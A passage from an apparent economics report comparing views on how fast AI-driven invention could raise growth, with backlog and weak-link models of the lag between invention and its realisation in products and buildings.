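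It is unclear whether Amodei still stands by the tenfold estimate. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, the part about scientific progress gives no new multiple but says much more about regulatory approval. He writes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in the US or Europe, and that AI will "simply jam or overload this system" unless governments reform it. This is close to Cowen's view, but Amodei thinks governments could remove the obstacle with "relatively simple reforms".

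### Five ways to shorten realisation

Better experiments would be the most immediate help. Forethought argues that if laboratory time is scarce and thinking is abundant, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing and analysing the most useful experiments. This would help with realisation as well as invention, because developing a product consists largely of tests. It would help less when a test is meant to prove something to other people, as with the miles Waymo drives to show that its cars are safe.

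Simulation could replace some tests. Amodei suggests that AI models could soon predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is poisonous and which dose to try. Trials could also compare patients with a computed control group instead of recruiting a second set of people. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept such methods, so that companies can stop running tests that have become unnecessary. But regulators cannot trust the simulations until somebody has compared them with real patients, so the first drugs of a surge would gain least.

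Stronger drugs would shorten trials even without simulation. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients if the drug's effect is twice as large. Many trials today are large because the drugs have only small effects. According to Amodei, the average cancer drug adds only a few months of survival.

The supply of people who know how to run experiments or build complicated equipment is another limit, and AI systems might ease it by managing human workers. Amodei describes an AI system that tells people in a laboratory what to do, much as a professor directs graduate students. Forethought expects a similar arrangement on the way to full automation, with AI systems designing robots and managing the people who build them. Ordinary workers could then do jobs that now require rare experts. Neither Amodei nor Forethought estimates how much time this would save. It also would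 not remove opposition from people like Fukuyama's shopkeepers, who understand the water engineers' plans and object to them.

Finally, some of the inventions would improve building itself. Forethought expects this to lead eventually to robots and factories that make more of themselves. The process could strengthen itself well before that, because faster construction brings the next inventions into use sooner, and some of those speed up construction again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough to produce a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes explosive. The result holds despite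 bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition matters because the first view predicts that physical tasks will be automated slowly.

The faster these five mechanisms raise realisation capacity, the more they matter. The imaginary country produces 1,000 inventions a year and can realise 40. If its capacity grows by 10% a year, it needs 34 years to catch up with the rate of invention. At 50% a year, it needs about eight. Growth would probably start near 10%, because the first improvements in building have to get through development, funding and construction at the old speed.

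### Inventions that need almost no building

Some inventions skip most of these stages. A person who discovers a new way of breaking into computers needs no factory or regulatory approval and can copy the method at almost no cost. A mathematical method for breaking a widely used code would take effect as soon as somebody ran it on existing computers. If a machine found better ways of persuading people, its owner could use them the same day over networks that already reach billions. Inventions like these would not necessarily add much to economic output.

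Power could therefore shift while the economy still looked ordinary. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, has already shown that leading AI systems threaten the security of computer systems, including those of banks and critical infrastructure. He also worries about surveillance systems that could infer citizens' private thoughts from widely available information. Forethought points out that dictators today need officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Software could replace many of the officials without new factories, but replacing the soldiers would require manufacturing drones or robots.

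Even when a weapon has to be built, it may require little manufacturing relative to the power it gives. Forethought estimates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit into a single large aircraft hangar. Making eight billion drones would still take a lot of manufacturing, but a force a thousand times smaller would also be alarming.

Defence often takes longer to realise than attack. Attackers can use a newly discovered software flaw at once, while every organisation that runs the software has to test and install the repair. Against engineered diseases, Forethought recommends germ-killing ultraviolet lights in buildings and stockpiles of protective equipment, which have to be paid for, manufactured and put in place. Slow realisation could therefore delay protective inventions more than dangerous ones. The extra time that a slow take-off gives governments is less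 useful if threats that need no building still arrive just as early.

### How hard is each technology to build?

Writers who hold this view seldom examine particular technologies. Denain and Ho make this criticism in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), though they find very rapid improvement in AI itself plausible. They quote the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Such a forecast requires estimating both how capable the AI systems will be and how hard the spacecraft is to develop. Denain and Ho say that people have thought carefully about the first but hardly at all about the second.

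They propose that researchers define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI (how many systems there are, how fast they are, and what machines they control), and then work out how long those systems would take or what resources they would need. They can think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and multiply. Earlier engineers designed distant technologies, including probes that copy themselves in other star systems, but did not state assumptions about AI.

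The criticism applies to Forethought's century, which is a quantity of productivity growth and doesn't specify when particular inventions arrive. Epoch AI similarly warns that gross domestic product may be a poor guide to when especially important technologies appear. The criticism also applies to the first view, since Kelly and Fukuyama don't work out how long a particular device would take.

As evidence that such estimates can be good, Epoch AI cites two predictions. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes. Both examples also show that a correct calculation of what is possible can precede the thing itself by decades. The proposed estimates would have to include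 the harder part, which is the engineering, money and construction in between.

### Dividing research among many researchers

The surge in invention might be smaller than the second view assumes. Trammell (2026) develops the idea behind his logarithmic formula in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He thinks growth models usually make an implausible assumption, that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and then probably repeat the process several times.

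In his model, useful research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number whose work people or machines can divide, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth keep accelerating.

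Trammell mainly has AI research in mind, but the limit would apply to any field. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. But today's copies also share their biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks automation would still probably produce a technological explosion. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit would rise. They could start by giving larger and larger groups of AI systems the same well-defined task for a fixed time and observing when extra members begin to duplicate each other's work.

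A tight limit on invention would slow a take-off, but it would also make the gap between invention and realisation less important, since fewer inventions would be waiting to be built. In production, by contrast, Trammell points out that doubling every input at least doubles output, because a second factory is as useful as the first, while a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. With a finished design and enough workers, materials and money, a country could build a hundred plants at once, but it would still be limited by the time each plant takes to build.

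## Third view: growth would come from automating work, with invention secondary

A take-off could begin with machines taking over ordinary jobs rather than with a surge of inventions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these as separate routes to explosive growth. Machines could automate research, so that new ideas help to produce further ideas, or they could replace workers across the economy, so that a country could enlarge its workforce by building machines. Replacing workers needs no surge of inventions once suitable machines exist, so a long gap between invention and realisation would slow growth much less.

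Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend this position in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where R&D means formal research and development. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' own views. Both men have since left Epoch AI to help found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate ordinary work. They accept that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be AI's most valuable use.

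### Where past growth came from

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett divide this growth roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for each worker | 0.9 | about half |
| Research paid for by private firms | 0.2 | 10% |
| Research paid for by government | 0.2 | 10% |
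| Better management, learning by doing, spread of know-how and the rest | 0.6 | 30% |

The government figure comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which traced how productivity changed after largely unexpected shifts in US research budgets. Fieldhouse and Mertens at first attributed about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity to government research. They revised this to a fifth in their December 2025 version, which would lower the combined share of research from 21% to 19%.

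Automating ordinary labour would affect much more of the economy than automating research. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. They conclude that most AI systems will do ordinary work, because most of the money is there.

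These figures indicate where most of the machines would go, but not where the first ones would be most useful. If research employs a twentieth of the labour and has a fifth of the effect, an additional dollar's worth of labour in research adds about four times as much to output as it would elsewhere. Firms would still put most of their machines elsewhere, because other people get most of the benefit of a firm's research. A government that owned some of the machines might put more of them into research.

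### Growth by copying machines

Today every additional machine needs somebody to run it, so a country that adds machines faster than workers gets less and less from each one. If machines could do the workers' jobs as well, twice as many machines would produce roughly twice as much, and some of the output could pay for more machines. For example, if a set of machines that runs a factory by itself costs $1 million and earns $300,000 a year after repairs and replacements, owners who reinvest half of that would increase both their stock of machines and their output by 15% a year. Both would quadruple in ten years without any change to the machines' design. The growth rate for real plants would depend on how quickly they could be built. Erdil and Barnett add that a larger economy becomes more productive through practice and scale, and think growth could reach ten times today's rate or more.

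Copying a proven machine requires no new idea, prototype or demonstration. Somebody still has to pay for the copy and build it, but machines can do much of the building. The imaginary country that makes 1,000 inventions a year and can realise 40 could therefore double its houses, clinics and railways using existing designs. Its economy would boom, but even if it could also realise twice as many inventions, 80 a year, its backlog of unused ones would grow by 920 a year. China's long boom, which relied mostly on existing technology, is a partial precedent.

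But somebody has to invent and realise the machines first. An AI system that does desk work can run on existing computers, whereas a robot that lays pipes or looks after patients needs a working design, safety tests, factories and buyers. Waymo, whose robots do only one job, took six years to expand from its first city to 14. Until general-purpose robots are in wide use, people will do most of the building, and growth will run into the limits that Fukuyama describes. So this view still depends heavily on the gap between invention and realisation for robots, although it makes the gap much less important for other inventions.

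The jobs that automation leaves out could also hold back everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Jones and Tonetti in which machines can take over tasks in both production and research. Growth still rises slowly in the model, because tasks are poor substitutes for each other and the remaining labour improves slowly.

### Speeding up only part of research

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that machines would take over research before most other work. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US survey of occupations. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for six of them, such as writing grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. Many of the other tasks involve handling tissue, running equipment or directing studies. They argue that machines able to do all 14 tasks could already do most ordinary jobs.

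Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not the Jones of the model above) models how much research would speed up if machines did only some of its tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats a research project as a set of tasks and its rate of progress as an average of their speeds. The result depends heavily on the type of average. If half the tasks become infinitely fast and the other half stay at a speed of one, the ordinary average is infinite, but the harmonic average, which gives most weight to the slowest tasks, is only two. If the laboratory then moves the money it saves to the slow half, progress doubles again, to four times the original rate.

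In the harmonic case, Jones's results for unlimited machine ability reduce to a short formula:

$$\text{greatest possible speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

Here *s* is the share of the research budget that used to pay for tasks machines now do perfectly and at no cost. The square is there because those tasks no longer hold up the project and their budget goes to the remaining ones. Jones assumes that a third of research spending currently goes on things other than labour, and he counts these as machine tasks.

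| Tasks that machines do perfectly and at no cost | *s* | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 17% | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks that machines already do | 33% | 2.25 times |
| Those and 25% of human research tasks | 50% | 4 times |
| Those and 50% of human research tasks | 67% | 9 times |
| Those and 90% of human research tasks | 93% | 225 times |

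A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until machines do slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however clever the machines are. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls quickly as more tasks are automated. With 60% of human tasks automated, machines have to become about 100 times as productive, but with 80% automated, ten times is enough. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not produce a tenfold speed-up if most of the researchers' work could not be done on a computer.

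Erdil and Barnett's list allows a rough estimate for medicine. If the 14 tasks mattered equally and machines did six of them perfectly, along with everything that machines do already, medical research would go at most seven times faster. If half of the present equipment and buildings did not improve, the limit would be a little over three times. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

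The numbers depend heavily on the choice of average. Jones bases his choice on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields and found values close to the harmonic average in the typical field. That study compared teams of different people, though, and machines may combine with people differently. With the somewhat weaker bottlenecks that Jones also considers, the exponent in the formula is three instead of two, which raises the limit of 2.25 to 3.4 and the limit of 4 to 8. All these figures describe the initial speed-up for a given budget. Later gains would be smaller if ideas became harder to find.

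Broad automation could help here by increasing the research budget. Progress in the model is at first proportional to spending, so an economy ten times as large that spent the same share on research would make ten times the progress, even if its researchers were no cleverer. This assumes that the prices of labour and equipment stay the same, which is unlikely at that scale. The result still supports Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI would speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

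Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy, much as in Cowen's argument about cost disease. Even so, modest accelerations are worth having. A 1.44-fold speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and over 150 years living standards would rise about 47-fold instead of 15-fold.

### Does the past understate research?

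In an April 2026 talk (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), Jones called AI's effect on research arguably its most important economic effect. He does not conclude that invention is secondary. US income per head is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, and he attributes this mainly to new ways of doing things. A covered wagon took five or six months to get from Illinois to California, while a jet takes less than five hours, and adding more wagons would not have shortened the trip.

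In the growth accounts, half of productivity growth is attributed to capital, even though, as the wagon example shows, much of that capital was worth buying only because somebody had invented something better. In the standard growth model, with a labour elasticity of 0.6, each point of growth in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7 points, including the effect of the new capital it brings in. When that capital is included, research accounts for about 35% of labour productivity growth instead of 21%.

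The official statistics may miss more of research's contribution. The 0.2 points for private research cover its spillovers to other firms, which the statisticians calculate from an assumed rate of return. The gains that firms keep are counted under capital, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that R&D added another 0.1 points a year from 1987 to 2022. The effect of government research on productivity is also hard to measure, because it is slow to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that it becomes clear only after eight to 15 years. They find no lasting effect from defence research, perhaps because it takes longer still. They estimate the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210%, which suggests that governments spend far too little on it.

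Erdil and Barnett anticipate part of this objection. They calculate that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about total economic value, but it is less convincing as an account of what people would gain, because a household with three cars gets little from a fourth and might value a cure for dementia far more. Making more of existing goods could still greatly help the many people who lack them, so the objection applies mostly to rich countries, or to a later stage of the boom.

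### Agreements with the other two views

Erdil and Barnett agree with Kelly and Fukuyama that thinking cannot replace experiments and physical work. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect automation to spread job by job over years or decades. They disagree with Cowen about the eventual growth rate, because they expect machines to supply labour to the slow sectors as well. Jones also saw some hope for this in his talk, since AI might finally make services such as medical diagnosis and legal work cheaper.

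Erdil and Barnett agree with Forethought and Amodei that growth could eventually become explosive, but they expect AI to automate ordinary jobs first and greatly accelerate science later. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI research, at least, might be automated early because its researchers are expensive to employ, it tolerates failed attempts, it is lightly regulated, and AI companies know the work well. A commenter adds that good coding tools are so recent that their small effect on science so far doesn't prove much. The reply also notes that Erdil and Barnett's view is close to one scenario from the other camp, a "full stack" explosion in which AI improves software and chips and expands chip factories.

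The order in which work is automated affects what people would see before a take-off. If Erdil and Barnett are right, several waves of job losses would make AI's effects obvious to the public well before growth became explosive. If AI research is automated first, very capable systems could exist while most people still have their usual jobs. The forum reply adds that governments under pressure from rivals might put research first even where ordinary automation paid better, because automating research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons could give a country more power than a broader programme that added more to its output.

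## Putting the brake into numbers

Kelly, Forethought, and Erdil and Barnett could agree on how many inventions machines will make and still disagree about the economy, because they make different assumptions about how many of those inventions people could put to use each year. Two small models make these assumptions easier to see. One follows a growing backlog over time. The other ignores time and shows how much extra output more invention can give if building stays as it is. The numbers in the examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

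### The backlog model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain what education does for growth. American farmers with more schooling took up good new techniques sooner than other farmers, presumably because they could better judge which ones would pay. Nelson and Phelps turned this into a model of how inventions come into use. With the letters changed slightly from theirs, it is:

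$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \lambda\,(Z - A)$$

*Z* is the stock of inventions and *A* is the part of it in use, so *Z* − *A* is the backlog. The left-hand side is the yearly change in *A*. The adoption rate λ (lambda) is the share of the backlog that goes into use in a year. If λ is 0.1, people start using a tenth of the backlog each year, and an invention waits ten years on average. Nelson and Phelps assumed that λ rises with education.

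In the model, *Z* and *A* are levels of technology rather than counts. *Z* is the level a country would have if every invention spread instantly, and *A* is the level it actually has. On a steady path, output per worker grows at the same rate as *A*.

Suppose *Z* grows at a steady rate *g*. If *A* grows more slowly than that, the backlog becomes larger relative to *A*, more inventions go into use each year, and the growth of *A* picks up until it equals *g*. The share of inventions in use then stays at

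$$\frac{A}{Z} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + g}$$

So the adoption rate has no effect on long-run growth in this model. It only determines how far practice lags behind knowledge.

In an economy with λ = 0.1 and inventions growing at 2% a year, five sixths of inventions are in use, say 100 out of 120. Each year a tenth of the backlog of 20, or two inventions, goes into use, so *A* also grows at 2%.

Now let machines raise the growth of *Z* to 20% a year and leave λ alone. (All growth rates in this example are continuous, so 20% a year multiplies *Z* by about 7.4 in ten years.) The equation then has the solution

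$$A(t) = 60\,e^{-0.1t} + 40\,e^{0.2t}$$

After ten years the stock of inventions is about 887, and about 318 of them are in use. The brake on growth is temporary, since growth in use rises from about 4% after the first year to about 12.5% after five years and 18% after ten, and tends to 20%.

The level of *A* never catches up, though. The share of inventions in use falls from five sixths towards one third, and *A* ends up 60% lower than it would be if use had kept pace with invention. An economy growing at 20% a year makes up a 60% shortfall in about four and a half years. In this version of the model, the gap between invention and realisation only delays the take-off by that long. The delay is shorter than the average wait of ten years because some inventions go into use almost at once, and most inventions in a stock growing this fast are new.

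Nelson and Phelps also had a simpler version in which every invention waits equally long. The wait has to be about nine years for the economy to start with the same 100 of 120 inventions in use. As with any uniform delay, the surge then arrives late but at full strength, and *A* is only about 143 after ten years. Nelson and Phelps found a fixed wait unreasonable because people should adopt faster when the unused techniques are more profitable. But a drug trial or a power station has a minimum duration, whatever the profit. The proportional version has no such minimum, so its figures for the early years are probably too optimistic.

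### Paying for faster adoption

In later versions of the model, firms can raise λ by spending money. In *Medium Term Business Cycles* (Comin and Gertler, 2003), a firm buys the rights to a finished invention and then pays to make it usable. It succeeds each year with probability λ, and each additional dollar it spends raises λ by less. If it fails, it can try again the following year. Comin and Gertler also let 3% of all inventions become obsolete each year. In the example, this would lower the share in use before the surge from five sixths to about two thirds.

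Comin and Gertler set the normal value of λ at 0.1 a year, based on how long earlier technologies took to come into use. *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2016) uses 0.2, which implies an average wait of five years. If λ had been 0.2 all along, the example would start with 100 of 110 inventions in use, and *A* would reach about 412 after ten years instead of 318. Doubling the adoption rate makes a fairly modest difference to the outcome of a surge.

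The response to spending matters more, but the evidence for it is thin, and nobody has good data on total spending on adoption. In Comin and Gertler's model, 10% more spending on a waiting invention raises λ by about 9%. They took this figure from a simple regression of the fall in equipment prices on manufacturers' development costs, and admit the estimate is crude. Anzoategui and colleagues use almost the same figure, but they chose it to make their model reproduce the share of US output that private firms spend on research.

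There is better evidence that λ moves at all. Firms evidently adopt technologies faster when they have money and expect customers. Anzoategui and colleagues followed the spread of 26 production technologies, such as tunnel kilns and CT scanners, in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 2003. When a country's output per head was 1% above its trend, the ratio of users to non-users grew nearly four percentage points a year faster. In the recession of 2008–09, the spread of three business uses of the internet in Britain slowed by about three quarters.

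A surge of invention would also give them a reason to spend more, because faster adoption would then bring a larger gain. In the example, a 1% increase in λ raises the long-run level of *A* by 0.17% when inventions grow at 2% a year, and by four times as much, 0.67%, when they grow at 20%. Nelson and Phelps similarly concluded that the return to education is higher when technology advances faster.

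Comin, Gertler and Santacreu (2009), in *Technology Innovation and Diffusion as Sources of Output and Asset Price Fluctuations*, simulate a small surge of this kind. More prototypes than usual arrive, and none can be used until a firm pays to adopt it. Firms spend more on adoption, and output and working hours rise immediately. In a version where inventions spread at a fixed speed, output and hours fall at first, because people expect to be richer and work less in the meantime. So the prospect of using the inventions sooner draws labour and money into adopting them.

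This evidence suggests that a constant λ is too pessimistic, but it does not show that adoption could keep up with a surge. For *A* to grow at 20% from the first day, λ would have to rise from 0.1 to 1, cutting the average wait from ten years to one. Using Comin and Gertler's figure, that would take about 13 times as much spending on each waiting invention. If the economy had been spending 2% of its output on adoption, it would have to spend 26%. The historical evidence comes from ordinary booms and recessions, in which output moved by a few per cent. Comin and Gertler solve their model with an approximation that works near normal growth, so the model is a poor guide to a tenfold jump in the growth of inventions.

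### What realisation capacity grows with

The example so far assumes that people adopt a tenth of the backlog each year, however large it gets. This assumption is less cautious than the constant λ makes it seem, because it implies that realisation capacity rises from two inventions a year to 57 within a decade.

The alternative is to assume that realisation has its own capacity. The three rows of the table have the same surge in invention and differ only in how capacity grows.

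| Realisation capacity grows with | Inventions in use after ten years | Put into use each year by then | Growth in use by then | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, at the old 2% a year | 122 | 2.4 | 2% | 765 |
| The backlog | 318 | 57 | 18% | 569 |
| Invention itself | 739 | 148 | 20% | 148 |

In the first row the brake is permanent. Output grows only as inventions come into use, and capacity grows only with output, so the economy keeps growing at 2% while the backlog piles up. The imaginary country that could realise 40 inventions a year was an extreme case of this. The first row fits Cowen's and Fukuyama's views best, although neither says that capacity could never grow faster than output.

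The second view implies something between the second row and the third. Amodei and Forethought expect the new inventions to improve testing and building, so capacity would rise with invention, but after a delay. That delay could greatly reduce the number of inventions in use. If capacity started at two inventions a year and grew by 10% a year, the economy would have only 134 in use after ten years, much closer to the first row than to the second.

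Erdil and Barnett can accept the logic of the first row and still expect a take-off, because they think output can grow quickly without new inventions. If building more copies of existing machines made output grow by 15% a year, and capacity grew with it, *A* would be about 146 after ten years. The economy would then be four and a half times as large, and nearly all of its output would be things people already knew how to make.

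The published models do not settle which row is right, because their builders had to assume an answer to get steady growth. In Comin and Gertler's version, a given amount of spending achieves more when many inventions are already in use, and less when the country's capital stock is larger. They added this adjustment because otherwise adoption could speed up without limit as the economy grew. Anzoategui and colleagues assume that adoption becomes more efficient as *Z* grows. They explain that the number of inventions keeps growing while the supply of skilled workers does not, so each worker must handle more of them.

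At ordinary growth rates, the choice between these hardly matters, because inventions and inventions in use grow together. In a surge, inventions grow faster than their use. If efficiency depends on *Z*, even unused inventions make it easier to adopt others. That is plausible for a better simulation method, which a laboratory can run the same week. But a better crane speeds up construction only after somebody has built the crane, so for most physical work it seems safer to let capacity depend on *A*.

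*Recombinant growth* (Weitzman, 1998) puts the limit in much the same place as the first row. New ideas come from combining old ones, so candidates are never scarce, and growth depends on how many of them people can process into usable form. A later paper by Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who worked with Tonetti, makes the same point with recipes. If a cook can include or leave out each ingredient, *N* ingredients give 2<sup>*N*</sup> recipes, or more than a billion for 30 ingredients. A machine that suggested recipes faster would not help a cook who cannot taste them all. However, Weitzman's processing includes much of the work of showing that an idea is any good, which comes before realisation. A machine that also did this work would remove part of his limit.

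The backlog model leaves out several other things. It treats all inventions as equally valuable, whereas firms would adopt the best first, so all three rows look worse than they should. It gives every waiting invention the same chance of being adopted each year, although one that firms have passed over for 30 years is probably bad. It also assumes that *Z* grows independently of *A*, but if Newman is right that developers need to see a product in use before they can improve it, a long backlog would slow invention as well.

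The size of the effect on output depends on what *A* stands for. For Nelson and Phelps, tripling the technology in use eventually triples output per worker. Anzoategui and colleagues count *A* as the number of different products or methods, each of which adds less than the one before, and productivity rises only with *A* to the power of 0.35. Productivity in the three rows would then grow by factors of about 1.07, 1.5 and 2 in ten years. The rows still differ widely, but even the third looks much less like an explosion.

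### The weak-link model

The second model asks how much output the economy gets from invention when building is scarce. It is a two-input version of the kind of model that Aghion, Jones and Jones used in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) to study automation. Let *I* be invention and *B* be building, in the broad sense of everything that turns an invention into a product, and set both to one at the start. If they matter equally, output *Y* is

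$$Y = \left(0.5\,I^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.5\,B^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At zero they are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/I + 0.5/B}$$

Ten times as much invention with the same amount of building gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. Even unlimited invention would only double output. If the economy doubles its building after the tenfold increase in invention, output rises from 1.8 to 3.3 times the original level, a far larger gain than another tenfold increase in invention would bring.

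The results depend heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the invention | Output with unlimited invention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

For a tenfold increase, the range is only about 1.3 to 4.3, so people who disagree about σ disagree much more about extreme surges than about moderate ones. Kelly would presumably choose a low σ, while Forethought assumes a σ of one in its 70–30 split between thinking and equipment.

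No one has measured σ between invention and building. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, which is close to the value in the example but describes a different pair of inputs. The equal weights are also a guess. Unlimited invention would raise output by only 11% if invention had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and tenfold if it had a weight of 0.9.

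Benjamin Jones's laboratory got a fourfold gain instead of a twofold one by moving its budget from the fast tasks to the slow ones. Output here would also rise fourfold if the economy moved everything it used to spend on invention into building, and those resources worked equally well there. But few countries spend anywhere near half their resources on invention, and many researchers lack the skills for building work, such as installing electrical transformers.

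The same formula applies to damage. If half of building stops working while invention stays intact, output falls by a third. Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could delay the benefits of AI but bring its risks forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

### Automating most of the work

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy uses an imaginary world to explain how weak links affect growth over time. Everyone in it is an inventor, and the number of people doubles every century. Each step in technology takes twice as much work as the last, so people complete one step a century. If robots do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, the next step takes 20 years, the one after that takes four, and the third takes less than a year.

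Clancy then supposes that the work consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and that robots take over 2.3% of the remaining ones every year. After a century they do 90% of the tasks. This produces nothing close to the explosion, because each step has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. The number of people available for each of those tasks grows by 3% a year, 0.7% from population growth and 2.3% from people moving out of automated tasks. That number doubles every 23 years, so people climb one step in that time. This is more than four times as fast as before, but the pace stays the same whether robots do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

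Growth therefore depends on how quickly people automate more tasks, and hardly at all on how many they have already automated. A sudden jump in automation causes a burst of growth that fades, unless the jump covers every task. Clancy suggests that people might still have to do some tasks even with very intelligent software, including physical work and the entrepreneurial work of turning discoveries into something useful. In this report's terms, those tasks are mostly realisation.

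His result fails if the tasks are not essential. If researchers could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, robots that only analyse data would be nearly as good as robots that do everything. Clancy thinks much of the work is essential. Kelly and the 2013 reply to him disagreed on exactly this point.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the effect of weak links on the whole US economy. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the importance economists give to such bottlenecks explains most of their disagreement with AI researchers. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that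 even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of just 13% in 2040, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner.

### Opposite paths, same crux

The weak-link formula has no delays in it, so faster invention raises growth at once. Suppose invention grows by 20% a year and building by 2%. Output grows by 11% at first, then more and more slowly as building becomes the scarce input, and after ten years growth is down to about 4.5%. In the backlog model, growth starts at 2% and climbs. A real surge could well combine the two patterns, with a slow start while the first inventions go through testing and construction, a few years of rapid growth, and then a slowdown if building had not improved. Neither a slow start nor a boom would therefore be good evidence about whether there is a permanent brake.

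The formula also treats building as a fixed quantity that inventions cannot improve, contrary to the second view. If building eventually grew by 20% a year too, so would output, at any value of σ. The results of both models therefore depend mainly on whether realisation capacity grows with the backlog, with output, or with invention itself. Growth figures might take years to show which, but a count of inventions in use would show it sooner. Five years into the surge in the first example, the economy would be putting about two inventions a year into use if capacity grew with output, 18 if it grew with the backlog, and 54 if it grew with invention.

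## Do firms already have more good ideas than they can build?

The example economy in the backlog model began with 120 inventions, 100 of them in use. People who expect the gap between invention and realisation to greatly slow a take-off usually imagine a much larger backlog, so large that a surge of invention would add little except more unbuilt ideas. Firms do begin far more projects than they finish. But a firm may leave an idea unbuilt because it lacks the means, because it profits from keeping the idea off the market, or because the idea is bad. More realisation capacity would help only in the first case.

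### How many ideas firms drop

Stevens and Burley (1997), in *3,000 Raw Ideas*, estimated that most industries need about 3,000 raw ideas for each substantially new, commercially successful product. According to a blog post, Disruptor League's *Away With the Innovation Funnel Process* (2015), they drew on the literature on development projects and patents, and on the experience of venture capitalists. A summary from the University at Buffalo gives the figures for the later stages.

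| Stage | Ideas left for each commercial success | Share that drops out before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw idea | 3,000 | 90% |
| Some minimal action, such as a simple experiment or a patent filing | 300 | 58% |
| Small project | 125 | 93% |
| Project that has survived detailed analysis | 9 | 56% |
| Major development | 4 | 58% |
| Commercial launch | 1.7 | 41% |

About 2,700 of the 3,000 ideas disappear before anyone tests them with a simple experiment or discusses them with management. Nobody knows whether they would have worked, so the famous ratio can't be used to estimate how much value firms neglect.

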